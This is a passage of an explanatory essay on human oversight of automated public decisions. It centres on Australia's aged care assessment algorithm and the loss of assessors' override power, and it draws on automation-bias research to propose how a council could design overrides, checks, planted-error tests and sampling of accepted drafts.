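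*Aged care single assessment system*, a report by the national audit office (ANAO), describes the tool as "a rules-based algorithm", so it isn't a language model. Documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers. The first covers what the person can do. The second covers how far existing help, which in Joan's case might include what her daughter does at weekends, meets their needs. The third covers "compounding factors" that make someone's care more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and help. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers. The third uses regression equations that aren't in the Rules. These equations weight and add up facts in roughly the way that the Allegheny child welfare score does.

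Assessors can also type observations into free-text boxes, but the algorithm doesn't use them. Julia Atkinson, a department official, told the Senate inquiry that including them was "not practical", and that they help the assessor write a support plan afterwards. If Joan lived in Melbourne, the laundry could influence the advice she received, but it would affect her funding only if the assessor let it change a scored answer.

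### How assessors lost the override

The department began developing the tool in 2020. In 2022, Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which actors played the older people. In a three-month trial from April 2023, assessors completed 22,002 real assessments. Atkinson told the inquiry that assessors could override the result during the trial period. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that early guidance promised them the same power after launch. The inquiry heard that the government decided to remove the override power in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget.

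Just before the launch, the department phoned the organisations that employ assessors to explain a revised manual. The software still had an override button, but assessors could use it only to recommend residential care or a short-term service such as end-of-life care. For ongoing home support they had to accept the result, so they could not move somebody from level 3 to level 4. There was no exception for First Nations people. Anyone who used the button had to enter a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessors' employers as part of managing their contracts, although it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first.

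The restriction comes from legislation as well as the manual. According to the department's talking points, the Rules prescribe the criteria for each level so tightly that a delegate can't approve a different level. On this reading, the delegate has no discretion, so the rule against fettering discretion probably wouldn't help an unhappy applicant.

Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Atkinson replied that the delegate's decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers accurately represent the person. This is a useful check on the facts and might catch a wrong answer about Joan's bath, but it isn't meaningful human involvement because the delegate can't change the outcome.

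### Limited funds, consistency and trials

The government mainly argues that funds are limited and the old system shared them out unfairly. Greg Pugh, another department official, told the inquiry that assessors' wide discretion had given people with similar needs very different packages, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20% to 25% of packages at level four, the highest, but up to 60% in some jurisdictions. Pugh also cited $4 billion in unspent package funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

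Differences in age or health might explain part of the gap between jurisdictions, but probably not all of it. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because funds can also accumulate when no local provider has a carer available. The fairness concern is still serious, because money that a sympathetic assessor gives to one applicant isn't available for someone equally frail whose assessor was stricter.

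According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the department also cites its trials, with 22,000 assessments from 2023 and more than 200,000 from 2024–25, which informed changes to the classification algorithm. Liao reports evidence to the Senate that the department never trialled the algorithm before launch. Both accounts can be true if the department tested the questions and used the answers to build the algorithm, but never ran the finished version as a binding rule.

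Taylor Fry, a consultancy, reviewed the 2023 trial data for the department, and its report is among the released documents. The consultants considered whether the data were good enough for a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a time before it affected anyone's funding. It was "out of scope" for the review to consider whether the system could replace the human decision-maker.

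The trial produced little data on some conditions. The two incontinence scales and the depression scale were each completed by fewer than 3% of the 22,002 participants, or about 660 people at most, probably because few met the criteria for taking them. Assessors rarely used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important these were. A sample this size is large for common problems, but it may provide little information about someone with an unusual combination of them.

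### Complaints about the results

Ageing Australia, an industry body, has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. The body has an interest in higher funding, and its collection can't show how often the tool fails, but it can show which kinds of case cause trouble. One was motor neurone disease, which can disable a person within months. The priority algorithm repeatedly failed to rank these cases as urgent. The charity MND Australia, in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), asked for an investigation of the algorithm itself as well as the complaints about it. On 3 June the government created a separate priority pathway for people with the disease.

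Other people have no such pathway. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) reports that a 91-year-old man in Melbourne died during a ten-month wait that the algorithm had treated as acceptable. That was a long wait for someone his age, though earlier care might not have kept him alive.

According to a commentary in Aged Care Insite, a trade news site, the tool combines 11 validated instruments, each with its own error rate, and the errors compound. This is only partly right, because independent errors tend to cancel out to some extent when a formula adds up several measurements. Errors do more damage near the boundary between two levels, where one wrong answer can change a person's funding. The commentary's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that no study has tested how well these integrated assessments predict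 the services people later use or what happens to them.

The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) accepts that the government introduced the tool for consistency, but concludes that it also rations care and limits spending. Rationing is unavoidable when money is short, and a government can do it openly. It becomes a problem when a limit on funds looks like a finding about someone's health. If Joan needs seven mornings of care and the budget covers only three, staff should tell her so. Otherwise, she may spend her appeal trying to prove that she is frail.

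### What the review figures show

Applicants can ask the department to review a classification within 28 days. Liao reports 989 requests for review since the tool became mandatory in November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. If the count runs to early June, about seven months, the monthly average rose tenfold, from 14 to about 141.

Some of that increase may reflect publicity and a new law rather than worse decisions. The Medical Republic says the requests concern decisions by assessment organisations, so some may not be about the algorithm's result. If assessments continued at 200,000 a year, fewer than 1% of the people assessed in those seven months asked for a review.

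By early June the department had finalised 606 requests.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not explained by the published categories | 65 | 11% |

Of the 224 decisions that reviewers either affirmed or changed, they changed 132 (59%). Another 65 requests are unexplained, so the share could be as low as 46%, if reviewers affirmed all 65 decisions, or as high as 68%, if they changed them all. Even at the low end, people who persisted to a ruling had a good chance of success.

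This doesn't mean that 59% of all classifications are wrong. People who appeal aren't a random sample, and they usually have a reason to think they will win. Some people with a wrong result never appeal because they are too ill or don't know they can. A changed decision also may not reflect an error in the algorithm, because the reviewer may have corrected an assessor's answer and run the calculation again.

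The success rate may also be rising. By the April hearing, the department had finalised 181 requests and changed 24 decisions, or 13%. Of the next 425, it changed 108, or 25%. This may be because invalid and withdrawn requests are quick to close, which leaves the stronger cases until later. If so, the 383 requests still open in June could raise the rate again.

### The override bill

Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, introduced a bill, co-sponsored by the Greens and Pocock, to restore the override. The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026). Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could seek a backdated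 reassessment.

The Senate passed the bill in mid-2026, with the governing Labor Party voting against it. The bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, before it can become law. In late October, assessors still had no power to replace a result.

Letting staff override only underestimates would help people who get too little but leave every overestimate in place. Spending would rise unless the government lowered the funding for each level. Parliament might reasonably accept this, since too little care does more harm than too much, but it would be making a spending decision as well as adding a safeguard.

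Before the vote, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised human oversight of contested results. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the government planned to develop the details over the Australian winter. The government has since added an escalation pathway for complex cases. Liao explains that assessors can use it to change the system's inputs, but the algorithm still determines the funding. This helps when an answer was wrong, but not when all the answers were correct and the person's main difficulty isn't on the form.

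### Robodebt and the Ombudsman's findings

Critics often compare the tool to Robodebt, an earlier Australian scandal. In February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae in Parliament whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*).

She was referring to Robodebt, a scheme that the federal welfare agency started in 2015. Software averaged a person's annual income across fortnights, and the agency demanded repayment when the average was higher than the income the person had declared for a given fortnight. People with irregular work received bills for money they didn't owe. The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt calculated this way had no lawful basis, and a royal commission reported on the scheme in 2023.

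The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry into the aged care tool in April 2026. Two commissioners called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026).

On 26 October the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes reports particular concern about results that assessors can't change even when they judge them clinically inappropriate. The department had also failed to comply with two of the Robodebt commission's recommendations. One was to provide a route to review, explain decisions in plain language and publish business rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions.

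The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, a department official had written in an internal email that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. The official meant that the model could be understood, while the Ombudsman was concerned that the department hadn't disclosed enough about it. An expert who had the regression equations could follow them, unlike the workings of a large neural network, but nobody had published the equations, so Joan's daughter couldn't follow them. The department released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it wasn't yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce an assessment.

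The inquiry did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. MND Australia's worry in April was therefore partly justified. The findings are good evidence that applicants can't see how the tool reached a result and that nobody can substitute a better one, but they don't show whether assessors would do better than the algorithm.

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The second ground is very wide, since more care is in almost everyone's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to its narrower escalation process. The government plans to open a new route in January 2027 for people in exceptional circumstances to challenge a result.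 It has separately promised an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, and expects to publish the findings by mid-2027.

That review could carry out the missing test by having two experienced assessors classify each applicant in a random sample without seeing the tool's result. If the assessors agreed with each other but not with the tool, the tool would probably be wrong. If they disagreed with each other as often as with the tool, restoring the override might just make the result depend on which assessor an applicant got, as it did before.

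### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

Research on American bail decisions gives some reason to fear that outcomes will depend on chance when staff can override an algorithm. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In some courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a hearing or commit another offence, and recommends a decision, which the judge can override.

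In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) asked whether judges improved matters when they overrode the algorithm. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used the outcomes of people whom lenient judges released to help estimate what would have happened to similar people whom strict judges detained. They then compared each judge's record with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, because otherwise a strict judge would look accurate merely for jailing nearly everybody.

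About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random ones. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less to dramatic events.

The study covers one kind of decision, with an outcome that researchers can count, but home care has no such outcome. If Joan gets three mornings and doesn't fall, she may still be miserable and unwashed, and the council may still have used its money well. The result is therefore more relevant to predictions, such as who is likely to end up in hospital, than to how much a daily bath is worth. Even so, an assessor who has just seen a bad fall may well overestimate the next applicant's risk, and it would be rash to assume that aged care staff are all in the best tenth.

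### Discretion as a limited budget

The complaints from Australia and the findings on bail are easier to reconcile if a manager treats discretion as a limited budget, to spend on the cases where it does the most good. Staff have only so many hours for a second look, and each second look can do harm as well as good. For n reviewed cases, the net number of decisions that improve is

n × [w × r − (1 − w) × s]

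Here w is the share of those cases in which the score is wrong, r is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong score, and s is the chance that the reviewer changes a correct score to a wrong one.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 cases and the score is wrong in 10% of them. Its reviewers correct 60% of the wrong scores they see and wrongly change 10% of the correct ones. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure in home care.

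| Cases reviewed | Wrong scores among them | Put right | Spoiled | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 90 | −30 |
| 50 chosen at random | 5 | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| 50 in which half the scores are wrong | 25 | 15 | 2.5 | +12.5 |

The same reviewers make results worse in the first two rows and better in the third. At this level of skill, review helps only where the score is wrong in more than about one case in seven. An agency can therefore gain more from finding the doubtful cases than from reviewing every case. It might flag people near the boundary between two levels, people with rare conditions, and people whose free-text notes seem to contradict their scored answers. A language model could flag these contradictions cheaply, and the assessor would still decide what they meant.

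The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they aren't. Denying care to someone who is deteriorating fast may be far worse than giving someone a morning of care they don't need. An agency can give the first mistake more weight, which would justify reviewing more cases with low scores.

A budget for discretion also mustn't become a quota. If the fifty-first applicant has the strongest case of the year, an officer who has discretion can't lawfully refuse to consider it just because fifty others came first. Anyone should still be able to ask for a review, but the budget should guide which cases staff look for, because relying on requests alone would direct the extra attention mainly to families who know how to complain.

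### Rules for overriding a score

Suppose Joan's council in England adopts a scoring tool as a default, and the tool proposes three mornings. The council then needs rules that officers can apply when they are busy.

The officer should check whether an answer on the form is wrong before considering an override. If the form wrongly records that Joan uses her bath, the officer should correct it and run the score again. Overriding the score instead would hide a mistake in the data and make the tool look worse than it is.

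An officer should be able to override a correctly calculated score because of a relevant fact the score doesn't use, a change since the assessment, or a condition the tool is known to misjudge. A feeling that three mornings sounds stingy isn't enough, but it is a good reason to look for a fact that explains it. The officer should be able to go above or below the score, but Joan should have a chance to respond before the officer goes below it.

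The recorded reason can be short:

> The score counts Mrs Marsh as managing because she washes at the sink. She has been afraid of the bath since her fall, and the social worker found it full of laundry. She should have help five mornings a week until a bath seat is fitted, and her case should then be reviewed.

An officer's written reason is useful when it is specific enough for a colleague to disagree with, which "professional judgement" is not. If only officers who depart from the score have to write a reason, accepting the score becomes the quicker option. The council should therefore ask for a sentence in every flagged case, whether or not the officer accepts the score.

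A large departure should get a second opinion. The second officer should read the file and choose a number before seeing the first officer's, because seeing it first is likely to pull their own number towards it. Reading a file takes much less time than visiting Joan again. The time saved would matter even more in Australia, where the ANAO counted about 113,150 people waiting for an assessment in October 2025 and every repeat visit takes an appointment from one of them. If the case is urgent, Joan should get the higher of the proposed amounts until the second officer replies.

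The tool's designers need to see the reasons too. At the April hearing, Australian officials couldn't say how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's result, so the department was missing an obvious source of information about the algorithm's faults. Joan's council could sort its overrides by reason every month. If several officers mention fear of the bath, the form probably needs a question about it. The council should then look again at earlier applicants with the same fear, because some of their officers will have accepted the score.

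It should also check how overrides turned out, for instance by asking after six weeks whether Joan had used all five mornings. A count of overrides doesn't show whether they were good, and the bail study suggests that a few people may be much better at them than their colleagues. Those officers would be the natural choice for second opinions. The designers should tell officers what they have changed, or the officers will soon stop writing careful reasons.

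## Designing checks that catch errors

An officer can override a wrong score only after noticing that it is wrong, and a social worker can correct the draft notes of her visit to Joan only after noticing the errors in them. People may not notice such errors reliably, since social workers check their notes very unevenly and Home Office caseworkers have reported far fewer faulty asylum summaries than expected from the specialists' samples.

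In ordinary work, nobody knows how many errors a checker missed. Researchers can measure this by planting mistakes in advice or drafts and counting how many of them checkers catch. They can also count how often checkers reject correct output, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Both counts matter, because a checker who rejected every draft would catch every error but also reject every correct draft.

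### Experiments with known mistakes

The best-known experiments on public decisions are Dutch ones published by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in 2023. Participants were given a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about that teacher. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. The 605 participants in the first study followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. The same was true of the 904 participants in the second study, but they were more willing to accept a low prediction when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

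The third study tested 1,345 civil servants. They too showed no special deference to the algorithm, and this time the ethnic pattern was absent. The researchers suggested that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. These results are only partly reassuring, because they compare advice from a machine with advice from a person, and people may follow both too easily. The advice was also a simple prediction, which is easier to question than two fluent paragraphs about Joan.

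In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets saw an aircraft for seven or ten seconds, judged from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under and university educated, who had done the same task in 2022.

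On the easier pictures, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the predicted rate of following wrong AI advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These rates are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. The raw figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are lower mainly because they are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the gap, but they acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers from one academy, they took the test three years later, and people who get into West Point differ from other students in many ways. The cadets were no better at accepting good advice, and both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Some participants were probably confident in their first answer, but the effect on accuracy is the same.

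The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates automation bias with an experiment on 2,784 people, who corrected the AI less often when correcting took more effort. The original study, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), showed online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written the figures themselves. Participants had to say whether each figure was right, and half of them also had to type in the correct value if it was wrong.

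Those who had to type a correction flagged fewer errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66% in the simple comparison, and unchanged once the researchers controlled for other factors). The extra effort seems to have discouraged careless objections as well as good ones.

The type of mistake mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of mistyped or invented numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes that required an understanding of the rules for counting emissions. The source table was on the screen every time. A council officer checking Joan's file might similarly catch a wrong date of birth but miss that a summary misapplies the eligibility rules, although the officer should know those rules much better than an online worker knows carbon accounting.

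Participants who were sceptical of automation caught more errors and were more accurate overall, despite raising more false alarms. A 75 pence bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, perhaps because it was small or because people were already trying.

A weakness of much of this research is that the participants had no stake in the task. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Of those that found it, five recruited online workers for jobs such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend, two gave experts a task unlike their normal work, and three tested experts on their own kind of work. These groups add up to ten studies rather than nine, so at least one of the counts is wrong. The three studies that tested experts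 on their own kind of work found much weaker bias, and all four studies that didn't find the bias also used experts on familiar tasks.

This is encouraging for Joan's social worker, who knows the job and will have to face Joan again. But the comparison is across only a handful of studies, which used different tools. Experts in research studies also aren't usually on their thirtieth file of the day.

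### Benefits caseworkers with an unreliable chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to council work, which took place in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. The participants were 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations that help people claim benefits, and they had four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps, the US programme that helps poor households buy food. The questions were difficult because they drew on real mistakes by government agencies.

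A control group of 31 people worked without a chatbot and answered 49% of the questions correctly. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had fixed these suggestions in advance, so that for some people they were right only 53% of the time and for others they were always right. The results therefore don't go out of date as models improve.

On average, the suggestions raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. But on the 35 questions for which some participants saw a wrong suggestion, seeing one cut accuracy to 18.5%, from 38% among people working alone. Caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04, and caseworkers reported following it about 70% of the time whatever its quality. Even people whose chatbot was always or nearly always right averaged only 76% accuracy.

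These figures can be used to work out how good a chatbot must be before it helps. If it is right on a share q of the questions, a caseworker's expected accuracy is

q × (accuracy after a correct suggestion) + (1 − q) × (accuracy after a wrong one)

and the chatbot breaks even when this equals the caseworker's accuracy alone.

| Questions | Working alone | After a correct suggestion | After a wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
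|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

This comparison included only four easy questions, so the first row is rough, but the pattern makes sense. Almost any help is useful on a question that most caseworkers get wrong, but a fairly good chatbot may do more harm than good when they can already answer the question. An agency could therefore offer suggestions on obscure rules but not on routine questions.

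The experiment may make caseworkers look worse than they are at work. Gosciak and colleagues asked them not to use Google or any other outside help, and the suggestions came without references, so they had to judge each one from memory. On the other hand, about 37% of participants failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions carefully, and the researchers kept them in the main analysis because real caseworkers are distracted too.

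Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a trial of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles and a 14-week pilot in real work. Use of the chatbot tended to decline during the pilot. A live pilot like this can show whether staff want a tool, but measuring how many of the tool's mistakes they catch requires someone to work out the right answers independently.

Interview evidence is more encouraging. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed front-line officials about algorithmic tools and found that they usually combined the tool's output with their own judgement. Some ignored the output, and few simply deferred to it. Officials may well work this way, but their own accounts aren't enough to establish that they are vigilant, since the Los Angeles caseworkers were very poor judges of their chatbot.

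### Green's argument against oversight rules

If people often miss errors, a law that requires a person to check may achieve less than intended. Green (2021) argues that such a law can also do harm. Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. These policies depend on the person noticing when the algorithm is wrong, and the evidence suggests that people mostly can't do this reliably. The requirement still makes a flawed or controversial tool seem safe enough to adopt. When the tool harms somebody, the agency and the supplier can blame the employee who approved the output.

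Suppose Joan's council was considering a scoring tool that consistently underrated fear of falling. Councillors might have refused to buy it without a human check, but they approve it with one. The officer accepts three mornings for Joan along with forty other results, and then receives the complaint. On Green's account, the check has made Joan worse off because it led councillors to approve the tool.

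Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and give evidence that its proposed human checks work. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the tool only if it won approval.

*Humans in the Loop* (2023), an American law review article, accepts much of the diagnosis but draws a different lesson. It criticises lawmakers for dividing work between people and machines according to what each is supposed to do better, then simply adding a person to the process. It draws on human factors engineering, the study of how equipment and working conditions affect performance, and recommends regulating the whole system of person and machine. For Joan's council, that would mean asking how many files the officer has to check, what the screen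 shows first and whether anyone will support the officer who disagrees with the tool.

Gosciak and colleagues' results support a second reply, that a check that misses many errors can still be part of a process that works better than the old one. Their caseworkers were bad at spotting wrong suggestions, but they still did better with the chatbot than without it. Green could answer that an average gain doesn't help the people whose caseworker would have been right without the chatbot, and that agencies rarely measure how many people are helped or harmed.

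The evidence from experts on familiar work also suggests that the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too sweeping. How well they do it varies with the task and the mistake. If anything, this strengthens Green's practical case, because an agency can't know whether its own check works without testing it. Getting public approval for every tool would be a heavy burden for a small council that wants software to tidy its letters. Requiring evidence that its check works would be much less demanding, and the council can start collecting that evidence before any law requires it.

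### Forming a view before seeing the output

The officer should start by writing down a provisional answer. With a scoring tool, the officer could read the assessment and write a line such as "five mornings until the bath seat is fitted" before opening the score. If the tool then gives three mornings, the officer has to explain the difference.

Ziadeh and Knoche cite several studies in which people who formed a view before seeing the AI's recommendation relied on it less, used it more appropriately and decided more accurately. Forming a view first is probably the best-supported step in the procedure, though the studies weren't of council staff. The West Point experiment used this order throughout, so it can't show how much difference the order made, but it suggests that people who have committed themselves to a wrong answer may cling to it. That is another reason to ask for a written explanation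 even when the officer accepts the score.

Applying the rule to summaries would lose the council most of the time it hoped to save, because an officer who reads the whole file first no longer needs a summary. A quicker version is for the social worker who met Joan to list the three or four most important facts before generating the summary. The officer can then compare the two in a minute. If fear of the bath is on the list but missing from the summary, something has gone wrong. Nobody seems to have tested this shortcut, and it depends on the social worker choosing the right facts.

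### Checking against the source

A reader who only asks whether a summary sounds right will catch little beyond clumsy sentences, so the officer has to check it against the file. Following references from the summary won't reveal omissions. The officer should therefore also start from the documents, perhaps the assessment, the hospital letter and the latest phone note, and check that the summary includes the main point of each. Ziadeh and Knoche warn that tired people may look only at the passages an AI has highlighted, so references could make omissions harder to notice.

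The evidence for checking a summary against the source file is weaker than common sense would suggest. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people using a chatbot to answer questions. Consulting an AI improved their accuracy, but consulting other sources did not. People may have turned to other sources when a question was especially hard, and searching for an answer is different from opening a file that certainly contains it. Gosciak and colleagues recommend showing caseworkers exact quotations from the policy, and are testing whether this improves accuracy. Beck and colleagues' work with emissions tables suggests that access to the source works well for catching wrong numbers but poorly for catching wrong interpretations. Someone checking a summary for an eligibility decision therefore needs both the file and knowledge of the eligibility rules.

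Software can compare every name, date and amount in Joan's letter with the case system more reliably than a person can, and stop the letter if any differ. The officer can then concentrate on what software can't easily check, such as whether "manages with some difficulty" fairly describes Joan's use of the bathroom.

### Protecting time for the check

In the Financial Times in February 2025, Ben Green said one reason oversight fails is that overseers have tight schedules and many cases, according to the Ford School (2025), the public policy school where he teaches. Suppose Joan's council produces 2,000 AI drafts a month and wants ten minutes of checking for each. That is 333 hours a month, or more than two full-time jobs. Unless the council hires more people or takes other work away from existing staff, they won't have time to check each draft for ten minutes.

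The benefit of the ten minutes is harder to estimate. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, time spent and accuracy were almost uncorrelated in the raw data. After adjustment for other differences, slower participants caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. Participants spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on right ones (55), so mistakes didn't usually slow them down. In Los Angeles, caseworkers took 37 seconds a question with suggestions and 38 without.

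Neither study randomly gave some people more time than others, so neither can show what effect extra time has. A council could test this by randomly assigning officers to two groups and giving both the same drafts with different time limits. Meanwhile, it is reasonable to protect the time officers have for checking, because even a motivated officer can't compare a summary with three documents in thirty seconds. Managers should also exclude the number of drafts checked from any target for cases closed.

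### Matching the check to the stakes

Ten minutes would be wasted on a message confirming that Joan's form has arrived, and might be too little for a summary that leads to the withdrawal of her care. The council should decide the depth of each check in advance, according to how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could put it right. One possible scale is this:

| AI output | Check before use |
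|---|---|
| Reply that a form has arrived | None, but staff review a sample every month |
| Letter confirming a visit | Software compares the name, date and address with the case system |
| Summary for a first decision on care | Someone who has met the person compares it with the main documents |
| Summary for a refusal or a cut in care | A second officer reads the full file before seeing the summary |

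No experiment described here tested a scale like this. The reason to use one is that hours are limited and some mistakes do much more harm than others. If officers closely check only the files that the tool flags as doubtful, they may relax about the rest, including a file like Joan's, which the tool would not flag because it had no information about the laundry. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI that withheld its prediction in some cases. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, the cases in which a clinician misses a problem that is there. One explanation is that people take a missing prediction as a sign that nothing is wrong.

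### Planting known errors

A council can use the researchers' method to test its own staff. It takes AI drafts from closed cases, puts a mistake in each, mixes them with the ordinary work and counts how many of the mistakes the officers catch. Airport security has long done something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

Suppose officers catch 60 of 100 planted errors. The council produces 2,000 drafts a month and 5% of them, or 100, are faulty. If N is the number of drafts, f the share that are faulty and c the share of faults that officers catch, then

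faulty drafts that pass = N × f × (1 − c) = 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 40

So about 40 faulty drafts go out each month, even though a person has approved every one. Because the test used only 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could easily be from 50% to 70%, which would mean 30 to 50 faulty drafts a month.

The estimate depends on the planted errors resembling the real ones. Suppose 50 of the planted errors were wrong dates, of which officers caught 45, and 50 were missing facts, of which they caught 15, for the same total of 60. If four-fifths of the tool's real faults are missing facts, officers will catch only about 42% of all real faults (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30%), and 58 of every 100 faulty drafts will pass instead of 40. Wrong dates are easy to plant, so a carelessly designed test will overstate how many errors the check catches. The best planted errors are copies of mistakes the tool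 has made before, such as a remark by Joan's daughter that it attributed to Joan.

Planting errors also requires some precautions. The case system must prevent a planted draft from reaching a real person or a real file, even if an officer approves it. Staff should know that the council plants errors, though not where, and managers should use the results to improve the check rather than to punish individuals. Otherwise, officers will spend their time hunting for traps. A hundred planted errors in a month would also double the number of faulty drafts. People generally find common faults easier to spot than rare ones, so officers would do better in the test than on a normal day. Spreading the hundred over four or five months would reduce this effect.

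It is less clear whether planting errors makes anyone more careful. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, starting with three wrong figures in a row rather than three right ones made no difference to participants' later work. But participants had to notice the errors for themselves, whereas a council can tell an officer the same afternoon, "You missed that the hospital letter mentions a second fall."

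Officers may also benefit from hearing how the tool fails in general. West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when told that testing was unfinished, so they did use this kind of information. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people with no relevant expertise to make parole decisions. Displaying possible ethnic bias in the AI made their decisions less biased than when they worked alone, and slightly fairer than when they had AI advice without the display. Because the bias figures were randomly generated, the experiment is evidence that a warning changes behaviour, but it does not show whether people can use a true warning to find the cases where a tool is biased.

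### Sampling the drafts that staff accepted

The calculation above assumed that 5% of drafts were faulty. To find the real figure, the council also has to check drafts that officers approved, because corrections show only the faults officers noticed. Each month it could pick approved drafts at random and ask an experienced colleague to compare each one with the full file.

The colleague should read the file before learning what the first officer changed, as with a second opinion on a score. Beck and colleagues are wary of studies that measure quality by how often reviewers agree, since reviewers who start from the same AI draft can make the same mistake.

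If officers caught 60 faults and 40 got through, about 2% of the roughly 1,940 accepted drafts would be faulty. A sample of 100 would contain about two faulty drafts on average, but could easily contain none or five by chance. The council would do better to combine results over several months. It might find six in a sample of 300, which would still only narrow the rate to between about 1% and 4%. Taking extra drafts from high-stakes decisions would make the sample more useful, as long as the council counts them separately.

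Sampling has a longer record in public administration than planting errors does. US states already review samples of food stamp cases, and the federal government publishes data on the mistakes. Gosciak and colleagues used this data to write their questions. The reviews let an agency measure its errors without relying on complaints, but they are slow. By the time a reviewer finds a faulty summary, Joan may have been living with three mornings for a month, so staff should reopen her case as well as count the mistake.

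### Reading an override rate

The council will also have a log of overrides, which is the cheapest figure to collect and the easiest to misread. Suppose officers override 3% of the tool's outputs. A supplier might present this as proof that the tool is 97% accurate. A manager might present it as proof that officers are paying attention. Either could be true, and so could several other things:

| Outputs the tool gets wrong | What officers do | Override rate | Mistakes left in 1,000 cases |
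|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Catch every error | 3% | 0 |
| 6% | Catch half | 3% | 30 |
| 9% | Catch a third | 3% | 60 |
| 0% | Wrongly change 30 good outputs | 3% | 30 |

In general, if e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of those that officers catch and s the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change, then

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × s

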